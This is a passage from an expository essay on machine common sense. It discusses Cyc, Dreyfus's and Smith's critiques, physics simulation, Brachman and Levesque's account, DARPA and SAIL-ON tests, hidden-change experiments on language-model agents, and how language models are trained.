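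But then the statue no longer inherits even the properties it should share with the bronze. Somebody has to add that a statue weighs as much as its bronze and is in the same place, though it may be much younger. A reviewer who checked the original assertions one at a time would probably have approved both, because the mistake appears only when the engine combines them. In a knowledge base with millions of assertions, nobody can check all the combinations.

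### Who corrects the mistakes

Defenders of large knowledge bases can accept all these examples and answer that a default only has to hold usually. For this reason, most rules in CycL are marked as true by default. When a default fails, somebody will notice the wrong conclusion, trace it back through the chain of assertions and correct the source. People also manage well enough with rules of thumb that have exceptions.

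This answer works for some uses of defaults but not for others. McCarthy distinguished seven uses, one of which is as a convention for communication. Suppose I hire you to build a cage for my bird and you leave off the top. I don't have to pay, even though I never said the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin and I complain that you wasted money on a top, a judge will say I should have mentioned that it couldn't fly. The convention works even if most caged birds can't fly, because it makes one person responsible for reporting the exception.

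The people who maintain a database can follow a similar convention by entering every exception that matters. A hospital researcher querying Cyc is in roughly this situation, and can reject a strange answer before anyone acts on it. Each correction stays in the knowledge base for the next user, so the system should improve as long as people keep asking similar questions.

A machine on its own in a new situation has to use defaults as conjectures about the world, which is another of McCarthy's senses. Nobody has agreed to tell it about the potato. If its knowledge base doesn't mention one, the people who built it may simply never have thought of it. The machine may also discover its mistake only after acting on it, when a correction can help only in future cases.

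A rule that usually holds is also less reliable when something strange is already happening, which is when open-world competence matters most. The rule that a red light soon turns green may hold on 999 trips out of 1,000. But a car that has already waited five minutes is probably on the one trip where it fails, and the rule's record is little help in deciding what to do there.

A machine doesn't necessarily have to foresee an exception to deal with it. A driver who turns the key and hears nothing can start looking for the reason without ever having considered a potato in the tailpipe. To do the same, a machine needs knowledge about how actions fail, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a neglected subject. In one standard formalization, you can spend a million dollars at any time, and if you don't have the money, the axioms don't guarantee any particular result. They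 don't distinguish an action that nobody could even attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from one that a person could attempt but should expect to fail, such as withdrawing more money than is in the account. A robot trying to crack a hard-boiled egg into a bowl would need such distinctions to decide whether to try again, peel the egg or fetch another.

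## Common sense that may not consist of sentences

A cook who taps an egg too gently taps it again a little harder, and usually can't say how much harder. Cyc's developers assumed that common sense mostly consists of things people could say but don't bother to. Dreyfus, who had criticized AI since 1965, thought it consists largely of skills like the cook's. If he was right, Cyc's developers were trying to collect many assertions that people never had.

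### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He thought AI researchers had mistaken know-how for a huge set of unspoken beliefs.

Hubert Dreyfus relied on his brother Stuart's account of how people learn chess. A beginner follows rules about features anyone can identify, such as how many pieces each side has left. A more experienced player notices things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later sees the position in terms of a goal. A grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. Feigenbaum had argued that people who learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must still be using invisible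 ones.

In his view, adults are grandmasters of ordinary life. When they walk into a living room, they ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and they don't notice whether the windows are open until the room gets hot. A visitor to a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room could have a full list of its contents and still not know what to pay attention to or how to behave.

These descriptions fit everyday experience, but they are weak evidence about the brain, since people could be applying rules without being aware of it. AI researchers had argued that symbols and rules must be at work because nobody had proposed another mechanism. By 1992 Dreyfus could point to neural networks, which learn from examples of situations and suitable responses without anyone writing rules for them. This removed one argument for rules, but it didn't show that people don't use them.

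### From facts to situations

Dreyfus also had an argument that doesn't depend on what skill feels like. The regress he saw in judging relevance is part of it:

1. A fact has significance only in a situation. An open window matters when the room is cold or when somebody is trying to break in.
2. A program therefore has to recognize its situation before it can tell which facts to use, but which features it should look at also depends on the situation.
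3. A rule for picking out those features holds only if everything else is normal, and the program needs more rules to tell what is normal.
4. Those rules also hold only if everything else is normal, so rules alone never settle the question.
5. People do settle it, so they must rely on something besides rules. Dreyfus thought this was a background of skills, moods, concerns and shared practices that they acquire as they grow up.

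His main example is a children's story that Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's, used in the early 1970s. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Readers understand that "it" is the new kite. To work this out, a program might use the rule that someone who has a thing doesn't want another one just like it.

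The rule fails for dollar bills, cookies and marbles. These exceptions have their own exceptions. One cookie is enough if it is three feet across, and a child can have too many marbles. But a cookie monster would want a second giant cookie. McCarthy would have handled such exceptions by assuming that Jack is a normal owner of a kite unless there is information to the contrary. Dreyfus thought this did not remove the difficulty, because the program would still need a general sense of what is normal to recognize such information.

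The second step can also be circular. Suppose a program has descriptions of typical situations and detects some well-dressed babies and new toys. This could be a birthday party or a beauty contest. To find the better match, the program has to compare the relevant features, but it can't identify those features until it has found the match.

A program can get out of the circle by guessing. It could start with "birthday party", look for a cake, and switch to "beauty contest" if it finds judges with scorecards instead. Dreyfus called this an implausible and inefficient model of how people think. He may be right, but a machine doesn't have to work the way people do. The more serious problem is getting a short enough list of guesses.

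The regress also has to end, and in any computer it ends at the processor, which carries out instructions without looking up a rule for doing so. So Dreyfus was right that a system can't consist entirely of statements it consults. But the component that isn't a statement doesn't have to be a human upbringing. The statistical model that learned which of Cyc's search paths were promising served partly as such a component, although it only ranked paths for questions people had already asked.

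Dreyfus acknowledged that he had no proof that rules and facts could never produce common sense. He even suspected that no such argument was possible, because anyone who cites facts about the background to show that nobody can represent it has just represented part of it. His own example of gift-giving has this problem. He quotes the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu on a society where a person who receives a gift must later give a different one in return, and where giving back an identical object at once would be an insult.

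Bourdieu stated the rule that a return gift should come later and be different, so an author could enter it into Cyc. But the rule doesn't specify how much later or how different, and members of the society judge this by a sense of style. They can also invent a new kind of gift that everyone recognizes afterward as exactly right. An author could add typical delays for weddings and harvests, and each addition would help a little. So the list would plausibly never be complete, but Cyc would need only enough of it to avoid giving offense.

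### What Smith thought the encyclopedia left out

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991) responded to Lenat and Feigenbaum's case for a very large knowledge base. Smith accused them of "conceptual tunneling", or going straight from a broad intuition to a detailed plan without the theory that should come in between. Their intuition was that intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge, and their plan was to enter a million pieces of it. Smith thought they had skipped the question of what makes something inside a machine knowledge about the world.

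He compared Lenat and Feigenbaum's position with traditional logic and with an alternative he called embedded computation, in which a system's representations are part of its dealings with its surroundings. He thought they had kept too much of the traditional view, especially in how they treated use, context and participation.

Smith argues that what a representation means depends partly on what a system does with it. The assertions about Glass-7 could equally describe a law firm, and Hayes wanted to exclude such readings by adding more axioms. For Smith, it would also matter whether the system used the symbol "Glass-7" to find, fill and carry a particular glass. An encyclopedia's sentences are about the world because its readers use them that way. An electric encyclopedia could have far more sentences and still depend on its readers to relate them to the world.

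The same assertion can be true in one context and false in another. McCarthy's premise at(I, desk) is about whoever is using it, and it becomes false when that person walks to the car. Cyc's developers could replace "I" with a name and add a date, and microtheories were partly meant for this. But a machine that uses the assertion still has to work out whether it is the thing named and whether the date is today, just as a person with a perfect map of a city still has to work out where they are on it.

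Smith used "participation" to mean that intelligent systems are involved in the world as well as reasoning about it. Someone who wants to know whether a door is locked tries the handle, which takes a second and can replace a long chain of inferences about who left last and whether they had a key.

Dreyfus describes an attempt at MIT to build programs along these lines. Philip Agre and David Chapman designed Pengi and Sonja to play computer games without a full internal model of the game world. Their representations depended on what the player was doing. Such a program might use "the cup I am drinking from" instead of a permanent name like Glass-7, and the phrase would refer to a different cup when the player picked up another one. To find out whether the cup was empty, the program would look at it.

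These programs avoided some of the bookkeeping that a large model requires. Dreyfus was sympathetic to the approach but found the familiar weakness that Chapman had decided in advance which aspects of the game could be relevant. Tying representations to an agent's activity doesn't by itself solve the problem of relevance, at least when a programmer has chosen the activity. Smith's criticism likewise concerns what a system needs in addition to its statements, so a robot that kept track of its location and could try door handles might still benefit from millions of assertions about doors.

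### Lenat's reply about bodies

Lenat considered the demand for a body a kind of mysticism. He and Feigenbaum had acknowledged in 1987 that their principles might be useless or even harmful for perceptual and motor tasks. They proposed describing perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for Cyc to understand people doing these things. Cyc should be able to follow a story in which somebody drops a ball, even if it couldn't catch one itself.

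This was a reasonable reply given what Lenat wanted Cyc to do. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he described his goal as amplifying people's minds, as cars amplify their ability to travel, rather than understanding human cognition. Just as a car doesn't need legs, a machine that helps people think may not need to think as they do.

The television series *The Machine That Changed the World* contrasted Lenat's and Dreyfus's views by cutting between interviews with them. The counterexample to Dreyfus was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and couldn't read braille with her hands, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her.

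Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She could feel pain and emotion, her body had an inside and an outside, and people moved her through the world. She had also spent her life talking with others. Her case is good evidence that common sense doesn't require sight or skilled hands. But it can't show that a body is unnecessary, because she had one.

Lenat's own examples show why the question is hard to settle. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is instead "She pressed her nose up against it," they take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus thought readers do this by imagining themselves in Mary's place. But Cyc could reach the same answers from assertions that people often want pets and that a pane of glass would be between Mary and the dog, so the right answer alone doesn't show which method someone used.

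It is more useful to ask what a machine would need in order to answer particular everyday questions.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Can people eat while they are asleep? | A general fact |
| Can an adult fit inside a teapot? | Typical sizes |
| Will this glass leak? | A look at the glass, plus the fact that cracked containers leak |
| Has this milk gone bad? | Its smell or a chemical test |
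| Did that joke offend the guest? | The guest's face and voice, and what they think of the speaker |
| Will this sofa go around the bend in the stairs? | Exact shapes, and a way to work out how the sofa can turn |
| How tightly should I hold this egg? | Constant feedback from the fingers |

A system can answer the first two questions without perceiving anything, and Cyc was designed for questions like these. The question about the glass requires perception, but if a person or a camera reports the crack, Cyc can conclude that the glass will leak. Similarly, a sensor could replace the nose in the question about the milk. So an answer that depends on perception may still come from stored statements once the observation is available.

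The egg is a harder case for Lenat. "Hold it firmly but not too tightly" is true, but too vague to control a robot hand. Engineers would give the hand pressure sensors and a program that continually adjusts its grip. The program would contain numbers and instructions, but no fact about eggs worth adding to an encyclopedia. A robot cook would need this skill to do its job, although Cyc could understand a story about a dropped egg without it.

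Having a body isn't enough either, since the grocery car has cameras and wheels and still gets stuck at the red light.

### Running the world forward

A person thinking about the sofa is likely to picture turning it on its end at the bend in the stairs. Dreyfus thought people often use images this way when they stop to think. Readers of the story about Jack can imagine getting a second kite and notice how they would feel, without a list of the conditions under which people want duplicates. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered mental images when they estimated how much people know. Counting the pixels in those images would have given a total far above a million, but psychologists disagreed about whether such images were an illusion, so it was unclear what the total would mean.

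Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*, tested the idea that people predict physical events by running something like a simulation. They showed people 60 computer-generated towers, each made of ten blocks, and asked them to rate how likely each tower was to fall. They compared the ratings with predictions from a physics engine, the kind of program that calculates how objects move and collide in a video game. Their model worked roughly as follows:

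1. Take the positions of the blocks and shift them slightly at random, because people can't see exactly where each block is.
2. Calculate how gravity and the contacts between the blocks would move them over the next few moments.
3. Record what fraction of the blocks fall.
4. Repeat this with different random shifts and average the results.

If *k* is the number of runs and *f* is the fraction of blocks that fall in each one, the prediction is:

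```
predicted instability = (f₁ + f₂ + ... + f_k) / k
```

The correlation between the model's predictions and people's average ratings was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. When Battaglia and colleagues removed the random shifts, so that the engine calculated what would really happen to each tower, the correlation dropped to 0.64. The random shifts made the model better at predicting people's mistakes. For example, one delicately balanced tower would have stayed up, but both people and the model with random shifts predicted that it would fall.

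The same approach worked for other questions. People judged which way a tower would fall, how it would behave if some blocks were much heavier than others, and whether bumping a table would knock more red or yellow blocks onto the floor. Someone writing assertions might need separate rules for each question. The engine needed only the new weights or the force of the bump, and the researchers could read the answer from where the blocks ended up.

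An engine that also calculated how stiff things are could handle some of the variations on cracking an egg, such as using a paper bowl, without a separate rule for each.

The experiment is strong evidence that people's judgments follow physics with uncertain measurements, but weaker evidence that their brains run a simulation. A system that had learned from thousands of falling towers might give similar ratings without calculating how any block moves. The researchers could also adjust the amount of noise, which made a close match easier. They did not test anything like Jack's reaction to a second kite, which nobody has built an engine to simulate.

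### Where simulation stops helping

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), Davis and Marcus doubted that simulation could explain most physical reasoning. They argued that people draw many conclusions that simulation can't reach, or can reach only very inefficiently. They also argued that people make large, systematic mistakes that an accurate simulation with a little noise doesn't predict. For example, many people expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, although it goes straight.

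In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016), Davis and Marcus concluded that simulation by machines works best when the task is to predict what happens next, the information is complete, there is a good theory of the processes involved, and the range of times and sizes is not extreme. The block towers met all four conditions, but many everyday problems don't.

Incomplete information is probably the most common difficulty. Suppose somebody puts a closed suitcase in the trunk of a car and drives from Boston to New York. We can conclude that the clothes inside are now in New York without knowing how many shirts there are or how they are folded. A simulator would need to invent a set of shirts and calculate how they shifted at every turn. It could repeat this for a thousand sets and still not cover every possibility. One general statement, that things in a closed container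 go where the container goes, answers the question in a single step. Dennett's first robot needed to conclude, similarly, that the bomb on its wagon would move with the wagon.

Simulation also runs forward in time, while people often need to reason backward. A puddle on the kitchen floor could have come from a spilled glass, a leaking pipe or a wet dog. An engine can show what each of these would do to the floor, but something else has to suggest them as possible causes. Slow processes can be a problem too, because an engine that calculates a fall in steps of a hundredth of a second would need over eight million steps to simulate a towel drying for a day.

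Somebody also has to decide what the simulation should include. If the engine treats an egg as a rigid object, the egg will never crack, however hard it hits the bowl. If it tracks every fragment of shell, it may run too slowly to be useful to a cook. These choices raise the problem of relevance again, and a machine with an excellent engine would still need a method for choosing when to run it and on what.

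Physics engines support Dreyfus's view less than they might seem to. He thought skilled people usually respond to a situation without a model of it, but an engine models the shape and position of every object. Programmers also write its laws of motion explicitly, just as they write rules.

Someone could also state much of what the engine calculates. A simple stack falls if, at any level, the combined center of mass of the blocks above isn't over the block that supports them. But applying this rule takes measurements and arithmetic, and it can't be used to work out where the blocks will land. Writing a separate assertion about the outcome for each possible tower would be infeasible, because even if each of the nine upper blocks could be in just ten positions on the one below, there would be a billion towers. The engine applies the same few laws to all of them.

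Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a magnificent experiment that ultimately demonstrated the need to go beyond logic alone. Simulation is one way to do so, and Lenat's design allowed for it. Cyc already had a module that solved equations, so it could also have had one that simulated falling blocks and returned the results as assertions. For problems like the tower and the sofa, this would take much less work than writing the answers down in advance. But that doesn't prove that common sense is impossible to state, and for the suitcase, writing the sentence takes less work than running a simulation.

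## The case for common sense as one integrated capability

Brachman and Levesque propose treating common sense as one ability, of which commonsense knowledge is only a part. They want researchers to study how a machine decides when to use its assertions or a physics engine, together with the other abilities needed to act sensibly, such as remembering past experiences, pursuing goals and deciding when to stop thinking.

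### Routine, surprise and analysis

In their account, people spend most of an ordinary day on routines they learned long ago, such as brushing their teeth, walking the dog and driving to work, which take hardly any thought. When something unusual interrupts a routine, people first use common sense. They remember something similar and use it to explain the event or choose a next step. If nothing plausible comes to mind, or the step fails, they turn to slower analysis.

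TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* quotes Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque's book, which calls common sense "reflexive thinking" and excludes anything that takes a sizable mental effort. Tying a shoelace is routine. If it snaps as you are leaving the house, threading what is left through fewer holes takes a little common sense, but nobody would sit down to analyze the problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, methodical System 2 has no obvious place for this. In an interview with TechTarget, Brachman preferred Kenneth Hammond's continuum from intuition to analysis, which has common sense in the middle as "quasi-rationality".

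If this account is right, most tests of machine common sense skip the first step, which is noticing that there is something to think about. People usually have to do this for themselves, but a system given a multiple-choice question or a Cyc query does not. The account doesn't cover emergencies, though. A driver who brakes for a child in the road has no time to remember a similar case, so a machine would also need some trained reactions that bypass common sense.

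### The stuck light, stage by stage

Brachman and Levesque's book includes algorithms for interpreting observations and making plans, and uses a stuck traffic light as an example. A self-driving car's full response to the light would have about seven stages, and each needs something besides stored facts.

The car first has to notice that the traffic light may be stuck, even though the light looks the same after five minutes as it did after five seconds. An assertion that signals usually change within two minutes helps only if some process times the wait and compares it with the assertion. That process also has to ignore things that are unusual but harmless.

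Next, the car looks for a precedent. Perhaps it once waited at a railroad crossing where the gates stayed down long after the train had gone, until the drivers in front turned around. To recall this, it needs a memory of its own trips, which Cyc doesn't have, organized so that a long wait at a traffic light can bring back a long wait at a crossing.

The car then needs an explanation for the red signal. Kautz objects that any observation has unlimited explanations, and that a system can't choose sensibly among them without probabilities. To use invented figures, suppose that 95 percent of signals that stay red for five minutes are faulty and the other 5 percent are holding traffic for a parade, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of a fault. If the car is 200 times as likely to detect a marching band during a parade as at a faulty signal, detecting one changes the odds to 200 to 19 in favor of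 a parade, a probability of about 91 percent. With default rules, somebody would have to write a tie-breaker for every combination of clues, and Kautz thinks the number of rules would be astronomical. But the probability calculation can't suggest a parade unless parades are already on the list of explanations.

The car's goals determine how much of the signal's fault is worth explaining. The car doesn't need to work out whether the timer or the wiring failed, because the detour is the same. Goals also rule out some responses. Going to a different store makes sense if the owner wants milk, but not if the owner has already paid for an order at the first one. The car therefore needs to know the trip's purpose and how much delay or expense the owner would accept.

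The car's conclusion has to change how it steers. The car should replace a few blocks of the route and keep the rest of the plan. Making the U-turn safely takes driving skill, so the car then goes back to relying on its driving expertise instead of common sense.

The car then has to check whether the detour is working. If the next signal is completely dark, the problem is probably a power failure, and the store may have closed too. To infer this, the car has to remember why it took the detour and what it expected to find.

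Finally, it has to know when to give up. If the second and third streets are also closed, it should stop trying quick fixes and plan a whole new route, call its owner or go home. It therefore needs a record of what it has tried and a limit on how long to keep trying.

Engineers could build these stages separately, and programs for several of them already exist. The argument for studying them together is that it's hard to judge how well one stage needs to work without considering the others. For example, a car needs better guesses when it is about to drive onto a closed street than when it can easily check them first.

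### Frames, scripts and remindings

Minsky and Schank had worked on the recalling and explaining stages since the 1970s. When Minsky introduced frames in 1974, he attached information to each one about what to expect next and what to do if that expectation failed. A frame could also point to similar frames and the features that distinguish them. Brachman and Levesque compare this to "differential diagnosis", in which a doctor looks for the symptom that separates one likely disease from another.

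Schank's scripts fill in what a story leaves out. If we read that John ordered lobster, paid and left, the restaurant script lets us infer that he ate it. But a script helps little when events depart from it, and anything a program learns about paying in restaurants stays in the restaurant script. In his 1982 book *Dynamic Memory*, Schank divided scripts into smaller pieces that different situations could share, and argued that people learn mainly when their expectations fail. Such a failure reminds them of an earlier one of the same kind.

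In his best-known example, a man complains that his wife won't cook his steak as rare as he likes it. This reminds his friend of a barber who wouldn't cut his hair as short as he wanted. In both cases, someone who could easily do what was asked considered it too extreme. A search for matching words would not find this connection, because steaks and haircuts have almost nothing in common. A memory of the railroad crossing could help the car in the same way if it recorded what had gone wrong there as well as what was there.

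This work left out most of the other stages, so Brachman and Levesque consider it only a first step. Minsky later made a similar criticism of AI programs in his chapter *Part VI. Common Sense*, where he wrote that a typical program gives up when it lacks knowledge it needs, while a person finds another way to proceed, for instance by using an analogy. In section *6.2 Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, he added that knowledge is useless without effective ways to apply it, which themselves require large bodies of skills.

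### Starting from animals or infants

Other researchers have suggested starting with abilities simpler than an adult driver's. In 2020, Shanahan and colleagues argued that human common sense rests on an understanding of objects, space and causality that many other animals share. They proposed training computer programs in simulated three-dimensional worlds and testing them with experiments designed for animals.

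One of these abilities is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. It is harder to test than it seems. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes artificial agents built to mislead a test. "Achilles heel" agents have object permanence but are weak in some other ability the test requires. "Fraudsters" lack it but behave as if they might have it. For example, an agent that always goes to the last place where it saw food will often find food hidden there, whether or not it represents the food as still existing. A total score can therefore put a fraudster ahead of an agent that has object permanence. Comparing results across tasks that make different demands is more informative.

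In a 2017 paper on machines that learn and think like people, Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues started from what human infants understand. They considered infants' early understanding of other people's goals as important as their understanding of objects, and thought that people learn quickly partly because they have this knowledge so early. Tenenbaum has said that humans begin with "more content than we thought" and more ways of learning, some of them very smart.

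The two groups differ mainly on how much must be in place before learning starts and on how central other people are. Neither foundation would be enough for the car at the red light. An animal's understanding of space would help the car find a way around an obstacle, and an infant's understanding of goals would help it see that the marchers are heading somewhere. But the car would still need to learn what a traffic signal means and what happens on the Fourth of July. Much of Cyc's content is knowledge of this kind, which people get from their culture.

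### What Machine Common Sense found

DARPA tried both approaches in a program that started in 2019. *Machine Common Sense* describes one strategy as learning from experience, like a child, and the other as learning from the web, like a research librarian. Brachman and Levesque had more hope for the first strategy. They expected the second to produce useful resources but to answer questions without any context, as earlier knowledge bases had.

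The evaluators borrowed methods from infant psychology to test the systems modeled on children. Babies can't explain what they expect, so psychologists show them two versions of a scene, one of which violates common sense. Babies look longer at that version (The Next Web, 2021). A program can take a similar test by rating how surprising each scene is. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), members of the evaluation team, also adopted the psychologists' experimental designs, which help rule out other explanations for a correct response.

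DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation had improved at grasping objects, adapting to obstacles and changing speed. These improvements matter for open-world competence because no simulation matches the real world exactly. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave 11-month-olds and neural networks the same tests of what they expected others to do. The infants expected a character to go after the same object when it moved, not to return to the same place, but the networks failed to capture what the infants knew.

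These were small networks trained for the task, so the result is only weak evidence about today's much larger models. In *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk looking back on the program, Moore emphasized the value of the tests and the weaknesses in AI they exposed. The program produced better robots and better ways to measure particular abilities, but no system that combined those abilities into general common sense.

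### Hidden changes in Monopoly

Another DARPA program, SAIL-ON, came closer to testing the whole response to a surprise. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the program defined a novelty as something that violates a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world. It sorted novelties into eight levels, from new objects to new rules, goals and events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) defines events as series of changes that no agent directly and deliberately causes, which would include a power failure.

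One of the test environments was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that played series of 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point in each series, independent evaluators changed the game and kept the change for the remaining games. They could introduce a new class of thing (a new kind of card, for example), change an attribute of something familiar (a higher rent, for example), or change how the game represented things. The table shows the agent's detection and win rates, in percent, alongside the best competing team's results.

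| Change | Detected | Won | Best competitor detected | Best competitor won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | – | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 71.1 | 20.0 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 64.9 | 20.0 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 61.5 | 20.0 | 46.2 |
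| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 75.0 | 3.3 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 78.1 | 13.3 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 67.7 |

Noticing a change and coping with it were quite separate abilities. The agent detected hard new classes twice as often as its best competitor but won far fewer games. Its win rate was 28.9 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from four equally good players. With hard changes of representation, it missed about two thirds of the changes but still won more often than in the ordinary game.

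A high win rate therefore doesn't prove that the agent adapted. Some changes don't affect a good strategy, and others may hurt the opponents more than the agent. Monopoly also has a fixed goal and a short list of possible moves, so the agent never had to decide whether to keep playing.

### Hidden changes in computer tasks

A recent experiment avoids the first of these problems by making sure that each change breaks a strategy that used to work. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents based on language models, which worked by typing commands into a computer. The researchers built each test roughly as follows:

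1. They had a capable agent complete a task and recorded what it did.
2. A language model listed the assumptions behind its success, such as that it could save files in a certain folder.
3. The researchers' software made one assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only.
4. It checked that the old solution now failed and that a revised one worked.
5. Other agents received the original instructions, with no mention of the change.

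On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent when the tasks were changed. A model's success on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well it would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, 94.5 to 89.4 percent, but worse on the changed ones, 61.9 to 74.2 percent.

Singh and colleagues also had a language model judge how far each agent got in dealing with the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80 percent of their attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the problem in 78.5 percent of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5 percent. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 55.3 and 47.1 percent. Weaker agents tended to repeat what had already failed, like the car that keeps waiting at the light.

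This is good evidence for Brachman and Levesque's view that common sense involves more than having the relevant knowledge. Any of these models could probably explain what a read-only folder is. When the instructions disclosed the change, the agents recovered about 72 percent of the lost performance on average, which means much of the difficulty was working out what had changed.

The training results are less favorable to the idea that common sense needs a new architecture. Training a small model on ordinary tasks raised its success on them from 36.3 to 56.9 percent, but its success on tasks with hidden changes rose only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent. When half of the training tasks contained hidden changes, its success on new changed tasks rose to 27.6 percent, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. Another version, which trained on each task both with and without a change and labeled each action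 as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, reached 37.9 percent. So responding to surprises seems to be a skill that needs its own training, but a model can learn some of it without separate components for each stage.

These tests involved one change at a time, and the researchers kept only changes that a capable model could overcome. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that models adapt reliably in open-ended use.

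### A list of parts without a design

Critics can fairly say that Brachman and Levesque name the parts of common sense without explaining how to build them. Their proposed science would cover knowledge, reasoning, cognitive architecture, learning, and the ability to explain oneself and take advice. They ask how attention finds relevant knowledge and when an agent should give up, but Dennett and Fodor raised similar questions decades ago. Finding the right memory among a lifetime of experiences may be no easier than finding the right assertion in Cyc.

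Their book goes further than the paper by describing a world model of the current state of things and a conceptual model of the general categories used to classify them. Kautz thinks a moderately proficient programmer could implement its algorithms. Brachman told TechTarget that the book was "a good start" but that a robust system would need much more. In 2024 he told the Institute for Experiential AI that he saw no fundamental obstacle to combining existing question-answering abilities with other components in a larger system. This is a reasonable way to start a research program, but success on the stuck light example would prove little because the example is so well known.

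There is also no agreed test. Brachman and Levesque list this among their open questions. Until someone answers it, their claim has the same weakness as Lenat's, because a supporter could always blame a failure on parts that don't work together well enough. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) suggests valuing partial success on problems that require common sense above full success on problems that don't. Hidden changes are a promising source of such problems, especially if outsiders choose them after the developers have finished.

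Brachman complained to TechTarget that people couldn't give neural networks small pieces of advice, such as that there is something quirky about a particular traffic light. Systems can already use advice of this kind. The agents in Singh and colleagues' experiment did much better when their instructions mentioned the change. Brachman's later, narrower criticism was that he doubted current networks could isolate a particular belief and change it in response to advice. Adding a sentence to the instructions for one task doesn't change a belief in this way. But he also said it was "not inconceivable" that a system made only of neural networks could eventually behave sensibly overall.

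### The example of Soar

A more serious problem for the proposal is that researchers have been combining mental functions in one system for over forty years. These systems, called cognitive architectures, model the fixed structures and processes underlying a mind. Paul Rosenbloom, John Laird and Allen Newell developed one of the best known, Soar, in the early 1980s, aiming to produce general intelligence, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 158 Paul Rosenbloom*.

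Soar has not produced general common sense, even though it has a version of the step from routine to analysis. It normally chooses its next action by applying rules. If the rules don't settle what to do, it reaches an "impasse" and makes resolving it a new goal. It can then save the solution as a new rule, so that it doesn't get stuck in the same way again.

Brachman and Levesque could reply that Soar started with an architecture and very little everyday knowledge, while Cyc had the knowledge but not the architecture. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) supports part of this reply. It treats every capability as a product of both architecture and knowledge, and it proposes giving agents more information about their own thinking so that they can decide when to start and stop reasoning about it. Researchers were still proposing this in 2025, which suggests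 that earlier architectures had not settled how an agent should control its own thinking.

Experience with Soar also shows that a good architecture can reduce the knowledge people have to write. Suppose the car is planning a detour when the light turns green. The plan rests on an assumption that is no longer true, so the car should drop the plan. Programmers could write a rule for each such case, but *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports that this took much time and effort in complex systems such as TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft. The paper proposes having the architecture detect outdated assumptions, whatever the task.

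But this wouldn't get the car moving while the light stayed red. Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't settle what to do, and a rule to wait at red lights settles it. A car running on Soar would keep following that rule unless somebody had also given it a reason to question a long wait.

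## What language models and autonomous systems show

Soar's designers had to write its everyday knowledge by hand, as Cyc's did. Language models get everyday knowledge by learning to predict text, and they can now answer many everyday questions that nobody prepared them for. But they still sometimes miss things that almost any adult would notice, even when they evidently have the knowledge they need.

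### Learning everyday knowledge from text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the model has no knowledge of anything. Its developers then train it roughly as follows:

1. They give the network the beginning of a passage, such as "She knocked the glass off the counter and it".
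2. The network assigns a probability to every word that could come next.
3. A training program looks up the word that actually came next, perhaps "shattered", and adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given this word a higher probability.
4. The program repeats this for hundreds of billions of words or more.

The training program tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

```
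loss = −log p(next word | the words before it)
```

The loss is about 0.7 if the network gave "shattered" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave the word a probability of 0.01. Grammar alone can't reduce the loss very far, because "evaporated" is as grammatical in the sentence as "shattered". To predict well, the network has to learn patterns in what happens to glasses. Developers later train it further to follow instructions, solve problems step by step and use software tools.

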